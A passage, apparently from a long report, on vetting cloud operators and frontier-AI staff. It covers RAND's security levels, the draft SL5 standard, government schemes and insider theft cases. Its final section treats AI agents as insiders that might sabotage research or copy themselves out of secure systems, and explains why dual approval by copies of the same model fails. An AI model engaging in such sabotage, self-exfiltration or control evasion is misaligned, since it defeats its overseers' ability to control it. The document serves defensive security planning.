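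Delos Cloud, SAP's operator of Microsoft services, seems to involve the state more directly. According to european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*, BSI monitors and controls data leaving the cloud, and the service can keep working without updates in a crisis. adesso, an IT company that works with Delos, calls the updates "authority-controlled", which could mean anything from a signature on a form to a technical examination. There is little public information about how Bleu, Delos's French counterpart, checks its updates.

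German rules are moving towards S3NS's approach. The consultancy KolTEQ reports that BSI's new cloud security catalogue, C5:2026, calls for providers to authorise certain suppliers' updates before they enter the service. The catalogue becomes binding for assessment periods from 1 June 2027, according to KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services*. A provider that writes its own software may be able to satisfy such a rule with its existing internal reviews.

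### What inspection can find

Thales reports that S3NS updates an average of five million system components a year, or nearly 14,000 a day. Some of those components are probably copies of the same program on different machines, but the company's staff of almost 200 could still review only a tiny fraction manually. If automated tools flagged one component in a thousand, the staff would have 5,000 alerts a year to investigate, or about 14 a day.

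Such tools are good at spotting visible changes, such as a program that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar address, asks for wider permissions or matches known malware. They are much less reliable when a harmful function stays inactive until a certain date or runs only for one customer, because those conditions may not occur in a quarantine environment without customer data.

A deliberate flaw can also look like an honest mistake. Ordinary security reviews miss many accidental flaws, so a skilled developer could probably get a deliberate one past them. Access to source code improves the chances of finding it, but inspectors also have to confirm that the program they received was built from the code they read.

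Monitoring outgoing data, as BSI does for Delos, provides another chance to catch a hidden function that steals records, but it does little against one that destroys them.

BSI's autonomy criteria require a provider to keep the service running with its non-EU connections cut, and to test this every year. Passing the test shows that the cloud can keep running without permission from abroad, but does not rule out a hidden shutdown function that is already installed. When AWS launched its European cloud in January 2026, BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said this test still had to take place, according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*.

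The cloud's first audit reports were also limited. heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications* describes them as "Type 1" reports, which examine the design of controls at one point in time. it-daily's *Cloud compliance* noted that the stricter Type 2 audits, which test whether controls work over an extended period, were still to come.

### Fewer operators or better-vetted ones

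Technical controls can also reduce the number of people a customer has to trust. Suppose a cloud has 200 operators with dangerous access, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being malicious. The chance that at least one of them is malicious is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

If every harmful action requires two people, the relevant figure is the chance of at least two malicious operators. The chance of at least one is 18.1% and the chance of exactly one is 16.4%, so the chance of at least two is 1.7%. The table also shows the results for vetting that halves each person's risk and for a smaller group.

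| Operators with dangerous access | At least one malicious | At least two malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18.1% | 1.7% |
| 200, with vetting that halves each person's risk | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 50, with vetting that halves each person's risk | 2.5% | 0.03% |

The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented, so only the comparisons matter. Cutting the group to 50 lowers the overall risk more than halving each person's risk would, and vetting may not even halve it, because screening is poor at detecting rare threats. A provider can also count the people it has removed from the access list, but it can only guess how much vetting has reduced the risk.

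The group of operators cannot shrink indefinitely, because covering one desk at all hours under dual authorisation takes about ten people. A group of 50 can therefore cover about five desks.

All these numbers are based on the assumption that the operators are independent, meaning that one person's malice does not make another's more likely. Recruitment breaks that assumption, because an intelligence service that is paying one operator can ask him which colleagues have money problems. If there is a separate 1-in-100 chance that such a service has recruited a pair, then for the unvetted group of 50, the chance of two malicious operators rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and nearly all of that risk comes from recruitment.

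A provider can make collusion harder by choosing the second approver at random. A malicious operator with one accomplice among 199 colleagues would rarely get that accomplice as the approver, and each refused request would risk exposure.

An honest second approver can also be deceived. If approvers let through half of all harmful requests, a malicious operator's first attempt will succeed about half the time, and the risk for 200 operators will be about 9%, roughly the same as with vetting and no second approver. The company itself might also deceive approvers. InfoQ reports that sceptics have suggested AWS could disguise the purpose of commands it sends to its European staff. Dual authorisation therefore needs approvers who understand the commands. The main weakness of Microsoft's escorts at the Pentagon was that they lacked this understanding.

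### When technical limits can replace vetting

Vetting matters less when technical restrictions prevent staff from doing harm. If Nitro works as AWS describes, an operator who can send only a few fixed commands to a limited number of servers cannot read patient records, even if he has debts that vetting would uncover. A customer mainly worried about secrecy would therefore gain little by waiting half a year for his clearance, and should instead ask for evidence that the restrictions work.

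Technical limits can also protect data when the company itself is under orders, which vetting cannot. But each control still leaves power with some of the people who review code, sign updates, look after keys or handle the machines, and they become more important as everyone else loses access. A provider that vetted 50 such people instead of 200 operators could spend four times as much on each. For AWS's European cloud, some of these people are developers outside Europe, whom the local staff rule does not cover.

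Quotas and dual authorisation limit how much one operator can delete in an act of sabotage, and backups that the same operator cannot reach make recovery possible. But somebody must still be able to shut down a failing system quickly, and requiring a second approval could make an outage worse. The provider therefore has to choose that person carefully and keep checking on them.

A customer can exclude the provider's operators by running the software on its own hardware. Microsoft's Foundry Local, which runs AI models in the customer's data centre, can work offline, according to Stanciuc. The customer then needs its own operators and has to vet them. It still depends on Microsoft's developers whenever it installs an update.

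An AI developer has the same problem with its own staff. Nitro is supposed to keep AWS's employees away from model weights, but AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with very sensitive data to consider excluding their own operators too. The developer can do this by releasing the decryption key only to machines running approved software. An employee who can change the list of approved software could still add a version that copies the weights. The developer should therefore vet the few people with that power and require two of them to approve each change.

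## What security standards for frontier AI ask of staff

Security standards for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, base their precautions on who the attacker might be. A disgruntled employee acting alone is a much weaker opponent than an intelligence service that can spend years recruiting one, so how carefully an AI developer should vet the few people who can release its model weights depends on which threat it is guarding against. Most of these standards are voluntary. They are written for AI developers, but the stricter ones also affect the staff of any cloud provider that holds the weights.

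### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed the scale that later standards build on. Each of the scale's five levels describes the protection a developer would need against an attacker of a given strength.

| Level | Attacker the developer should be able to stop | Main demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic security training for new employees |
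| SL2 | One capable hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Regular training and practice phishing attacks |
| SL3 | A criminal group of about ten with up to $1 million, or an insider | Background checks for everyone, and repeated screening of people with access to the weights |
| SL4 | A state operation with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Monitoring of people with direct access, and occasional integrity tests |
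| SL5 | A state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Supervision of everyone who goes near the weights |

RAND first covers insider threats at SL3, though it warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. *Security* (2025), a talk by a leader of the SL5 Task Force, which is drafting a standard for the top level, estimated in May 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The estimate is now a year and a half old, but if it was right, most of those companies did not have the full set of protections against their own staff at the time.

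At SL3, a developer screens people every six months if they have access to the weights or other sensitive systems, and trains all staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND supports the training by citing a Defense Department finding about warning signs before arrests. The finding probably comes from PERSEREC's study of defence insiders.

RAND also limits how many people have access to the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on them through a connection that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them.

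The restricted connection can greatly slow theft, even by staff whom vetting failed to flag. In RAND's example, each of 50 researchers may take 1 gigabyte a month out of the secure environment. One dishonest researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to remove a 1,000-gigabyte model. All 50 together would need 20 months. RAND warns that a thief might be satisfied with a partial or compressed copy, and recommends assuming that the model is at least ten times smaller than it looks. On that assumption, one researcher could still need more than eight years.

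SL4 has two programmes for staff. One covers everyone with access to the company's internal network and is like those the American government requires for handling classified data. A stricter one covers people with direct access to the weights and is modelled on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the American military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. The stricter programme includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

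Requirements for cloud operators begin at SL3. A developer that keeps weights in a cloud must use machines that no other customer shares, on a network reserved for sensitive data. Any supplier whose employees could reach the weights must be as secure as the developer. RAND gives AWS GovCloud as an example of a suitable network because it is separate from ordinary customers. AWS also staffs GovCloud with American citizens in the United States, so a developer that used it would get local citizens as operators. At SL4, third parties may never have access to the weights or to the protected machines. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet these conditions, though a more specialised one might.

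RAND's security levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, only two of them specialists in insider threats. The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought model weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND does not measure how many thefts each level would prevent.

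### The draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the highest level into detailed rules. It is a first draft, published in March 2026 and written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data centres. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse it. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce.

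Every job at the company gets one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights.

| Level | Vetting | What the employee must accept |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, with periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, with closer monitoring | Also reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
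| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also dual authorisation and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with the most intensive monitoring | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. Employees at all five levels fill it in, and the company checks their answers against whatever sources a private employer can legally use. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, and the interval shortens to 13 months at SenL-5. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning from the monitoring system also triggers a new check.

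These intervals are far shorter than Britain's seven to ten years between formal reviews, but longer than the six months that RAND recommends at SL3, a level meant to stop much weaker attackers. Monitoring between screenings may make up for some of the difference.

The strictest rules apply in "Red Zones", shielded rooms that contain every machine connected to the protected network. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Someone at SenL-5 must continuously escort anyone not at that level, including SenL-4 employees and suppliers' staff, and the company logs everything the escorted person does.

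Suppose an AI chip fails in a hall that a developer rents in a cloud provider's data centre, and the provider sends a technician to replace it. Unless the technician holds SenL-5, a custodian has to accompany him. If the two-person rule also applies to escorted visits, each escorted repair takes at least three people.

Those escorts would be far more senior than Microsoft's escorts at the Pentagon. But a custodian of model weights may know little about power supplies or network cards, and could miss a harmful repair for the same reason Microsoft's escorts could miss a harmful script.

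Thiergart and colleagues also assign sensitivity levels to outside developers of systems and components. Local staff rules for clouds usually miss this group.

The arrangement has no national oversight. Thiergart and colleagues call SenL-5 a "clearance", but the employer awards it. The company's chief security officer or site security manager also approves the secure rooms. A company under commercial pressure could approve a brilliant researcher too quickly, and public authorities might not notice.

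### Whether private vetting can be enough

Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting system as the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances. They leave open whether it is strong enough, and they have good reason to doubt it, since a private employer can't search intelligence files. They consider dual authorisation particularly important because the vetting may fail.

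They suggest that governments could help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. A text attributed to the SL5 Task Force appears to be a later revision, though its status is unclear. It describes how a company could either partner with a government that investigates staff and decides who passes, or use the private sensitivity levels. The text says the government path provides "the strongest assurance".

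*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that American agencies sponsor AI company staff for clearances and share intelligence about threats. It also advises companies to employ facility security officers, who manage clearances at defence contractors. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme with personnel security as one of its main areas of work.

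Government help with vetting would give companies the intelligence records they lack, although spies would still be hard to detect. But the United States almost never clears foreigners, so a company that relied on government clearances for its custodians would in effect require citizenship, even if nobody had decided that it mattered. A company that does its own vetting can judge a foreign researcher individually, though on weaker information.

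Companies may have to make this choice before the standard is ready. The Institute for Security and Technology reports in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier AI companies falls short of SL5. The institute, whose chief executive helps lead the task force, expects AI to begin automating AI research before any company reaches that level, unless there is a change of course.

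### Why knowledge is harder to guard than weights

Both standards mainly protect files. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems.

The restricted connection protects a model because the model is enormous. A separate set of levels is necessary because a researcher can explain some valuable techniques in a few sentences. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even the idea behind the transformer, the design that modern language models are based on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

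Many more people need to understand the training methods than need to be able to copy the model weights. An engineer can use a model without that ability, but cannot improve a training method without understanding it. When an employee resigns, the company can close her accounts within minutes, but she still remembers what she learned, and no log will record what she tells her next employer.

A stolen training method can be worth more than stolen model weights. Better algorithms have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. A thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply a training method can use it in every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which will age.

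Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who were most worried about human sources. Their main concerns included careless conversation, bribery and planted candidates. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees. Like RAND's earlier levels, these are informed opinions about what could happen, not counts of how often it does.

The main remedy is to divide knowledge among teams. One team might design a model's architecture without learning how another prepares the training data. An intelligence service that recruits someone on the first team then gets only part of the method. But this division makes it harder for researchers to combine ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress.

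The demands on staff rise steeply with the security level. At level 3, the company screens new recruits for sensitive roles, looks for unusual behaviour on its systems and carries out spot checks. At level 4, employees disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure and get approval for foreign travel. They also take compulsory holidays, during which a colleague does their job and may notice something odd. At level 5, nobody works on protected insights from home, and some employees may have to live on site.

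Level 5 also has the clearest nationality rule in any of these standards. It limits access to people "within a single national clearance regime", such as cleared Americans, with "no routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign-national staff". In their summary of the level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow an equivalent verification process, so a company might be able to vet people who lack a government clearance.

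That rule would burden an American AI company far more than a rule about who may copy its weights, because the important insights are spread across a research staff that includes many foreigners. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each security level would require and leave companies to decide which level each insight needs. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be useful and expensive, but disagreed about whether they were worth the disruption.

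### What governments require and offer

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure behind it. They can show that they comply by following the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the law in some other way.

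Signatories to the code must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders. They commit to background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to the weights of unreleased models or to the systems that control that access. They also commit to training staff to recognise and report insider threats. The code does not require a government clearance or EU citizenship.

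It is sensible to choose whom to check by their access instead of their job titles. There is some doubt about whether the requirement covers cloud providers' staff, since a data centre technician who works for the provider may be neither an employee nor a contractor of the AI developer. A careful developer would specify in its contract with the provider whether these staff must be checked.

In the United States, section 1513 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, and the framework must cover insider risk. *AI Security Priorities* discusses an earlier version, numbered section 1627, as an example of how a law could set rules on insiders, supply chains and the workforce for companies that sell AI to the department. Because the duty falls first on the department, a supplier has to change its vetting only when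 the department writes the requirements into regulations or contracts. An AI company without defence contracts is unaffected.

The American government has also offered to help companies with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence, testing companies' defences and improving data-centre security. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, stresses that the scheme is voluntary.

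According to Just Security, the memorandum came a week before the June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, so the 120 days ended in early October. The memorandum does not require the agencies to name their partners or to publish how many people they have vetted. It also does not specify whether officials would search intelligence files for a company, which would fill the largest gap in private vetting, or only advise it on its questionnaire.

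The memorandum also directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An American developer's engineers could all be vetted citizens and still pose this risk if their employer told them to withdraw the service.

### Vetting and citizenship compared

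Most of these texts require vetting in some form, and only one makes nationality part of the test.

| Text | Who must pass vetting | Citizenship | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 to SL5 | All employees, with more checks for access to weights | No explicit rule | Voluntary |
| Draft SL5 standard | All employees, at five levels | No rule of its own | Voluntary draft |
| RAND on insights, level 5 | Everyone with access to the protected insights | One country's clearance system, or an equivalent check | Voluntary |
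| EU code of practice | People with access to unreleased weights | No | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law |
| Section 1513 | Left to the framework | No explicit rule | Binds the Defense Department first |
| NSPM-11 | Staff of companies that accept help | No | Voluntary for companies |

The draft SL5 standard mentions citizenship only in a passage quoted from NIST, which gives citizenship and nationality as possible criteria for screening outside developers. Thiergart and colleagues do not make these criteria a requirement.

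In these standards, where staff work matters more than their citizenship, though for a different reason than in a sovereign cloud. At SL5, staff must work with the model weights in a secure room. The room is for physical security, so it could be in San Francisco or Munich.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise

AI companies publish frameworks describing how they will protect increasingly capable models. Some specify more clearly than others which insiders the company expects to stop.

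Anthropic has been the most explicit. In May 2025 it activated a security standard called ASL-3, meant to protect model weights against criminals, corporate spies and most employees. It placed two groups out of scope: insiders working for a state, and "sophisticated insiders". A late amendment defined the second group to include the employees best placed to steal a model, those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic still had controls on these people, including two-party approval, but it did not promise that the controls would stop a determined insider. It has since revised its policy.

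Anthropic's models also run in clouds owned by other companies. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that senior people at those companies could probably access the weights, and that Anthropic was therefore probably not meeting its own standard. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied the same protections in its cloud environments as elsewhere, but he did not discuss particular cloud partners. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing what each provider's operators can access, and the providers and Anthropic have good security reasons not to publish that in detail.

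Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale of security levels. Its 2025 versions recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. RAND's SL2 does not cover theft by insiders, so the recommendation, read literally, includes no promise to stop an employee from stealing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Google may well protect such models better than its framework recommends, and it has more control over its cloud staff than its rivals do because it runs its models largely in its own data centres.

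OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists types of control, such as access management and monitoring, without specifying which attackers they are meant to stop. The company has also said that it runs a dedicated insider-risk programme. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to restrict sensitive projects to small groups of staff, who could discuss them only with colleagues in the same group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this kind of division for insights. It is hard to tell from the framework whether OpenAI expects to withstand an employee recruited by a foreign state, or an operator at one of its cloud suppliers.

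None of the three frameworks requires citizenship for access. A customer or regulator concerned about foreign recruitment would learn more by asking each company how many people can copy the weights, how many of those people work for a cloud provider, and whether any one person could copy them alone.

### Two criminal cases

The clearest conviction for AI theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in 2022, he copied confidential documents about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them to a personal account, while secretly involved with two technology companies in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage, which is theft intended to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

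Ding is one of the few publicly known insiders whom a citizenship rule would have excluded. Vetting at entry would probably not have stopped him, because he began taking documents about three years after he was hired. The draft SL5 standard would have addressed his conduct more directly, because it requires employees from SenL-3 upwards to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. An employee who is already stealing may lie in these reports, but investigators can check what the employee reported.

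Ding took technical documents, not model weights, so a limit on how much data could leave the machines that hold a model would not have protected the documents. Dividing up access to them and monitoring large transfers to personal accounts would have been more relevant.

In the other case, TechSpot reported that on 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty and the case is unresolved, so it can't yet count as evidence about how insiders behave.

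The accusation still illustrates what the standards are meant to prevent. A recording device could collect conversations even if every control on the weights worked perfectly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend rooms designed to block eavesdropping and bans on outside devices in sensitive areas, but only from level 4. Most companies would find such rules irritating in a room where executives hold ordinary meetings.

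### AI agents that do operators' work

All these rules are for people, but providers and AI developers increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to read logs, run commands and write fixes. An agent that maintains a cloud has the same operational access as the engineer whose work it does.

Insider-risk programmes traditionally deal with people, but Thiergart and colleagues argue that AI models which sabotage research or copy themselves out of a secure system are a distinct form of insider threat. Such a model already has valid credentials and a legitimate task, so defences against outsiders do not stop it. It could cause harm if training gave it aims its developer did not intend, or if somebody tampered with it. The company then has much the same problem as with a trusted employee who turns against it, and can use many of the same remedies, such as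 narrow permissions, logs, a second approver and a quick way to suspend access.

The EU code's provisions on insider threats also cover theft and sabotage by models, and they call for isolated environments that restrict what a model can reach. Thiergart and colleagues expect most defences against foreign states to help against misaligned models too, but they leave measures specific to such models to a later version.

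An agent can also leak secrets without any harmful aim. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase. When an employee asks it an innocent question, its answer includes a technique that only another team is allowed to know. Security staff at AI companies told the researchers they were increasingly worried about such leaks. Giving the assistant no more access than the person using it would prevent most of them, but it would also make the assistant less helpful.

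Companies already know how to secure ordinary programs, which follow instructions that a reviewer can read beforehand. An agent is also software, but it chooses its own steps, partly in response to text it comes across while working. A provider therefore has to plan for everything the agent's permissions allow, as it does with a human operator. Calling the agent an insider reflects this similarity, though the label might mislead managers into looking for motives.

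Background checks do not carry over to AI models, which have no debts, convictions, relatives or former employers to investigate. The nearest substitute is to test the model before giving it access, but tests only cover the situations that the testers thought of. A good record is also less informative for a model than for a person, because the developer may replace the model with a new version that behaves differently under the same name. Vetting people is useful even when it detects nobody, because it deters them, but this deterrence does not work on an AI agent with no career or liberty to lose.

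Citizenship rules also work poorly for AI agents, which have no citizenship and no family that police could threaten. An agent may run on a server in Munich while taking instructions from an engineer in Seattle, which would satisfy a rule about where the work happens but defeat its purpose. A European customer should therefore ask who can instruct the agent, who can change the model behind it, and which governments can compel those people or their employer.

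Dual authorisation may add little protection if both approvers are copies of the same model, because they may fail on exactly the same requests. If a model wrongly approves one harmful request in a thousand, two approvers with that error rate and independent mistakes would both fail on about one in a million, but two copies of the model could both fail on close to one in a thousand. A second agent from another developer would help only to the extent that its mistakes are different, so at least one approver of a dangerous action should be a person who understands the action.

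Thiergart and colleagues apply a version of this principle to AI research. Models may write and run experiments in confined environments with limited permissions, but any code that accesses the weights must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature. A cloud provider could likewise let an agent diagnose faults freely and propose repairs, while a vetted engineer approves anything that could expose a customer's data or stop a service. An agent can propose repairs much faster than an engineer can read them, so the provider would have to run only as many agents as its engineers can properly check.
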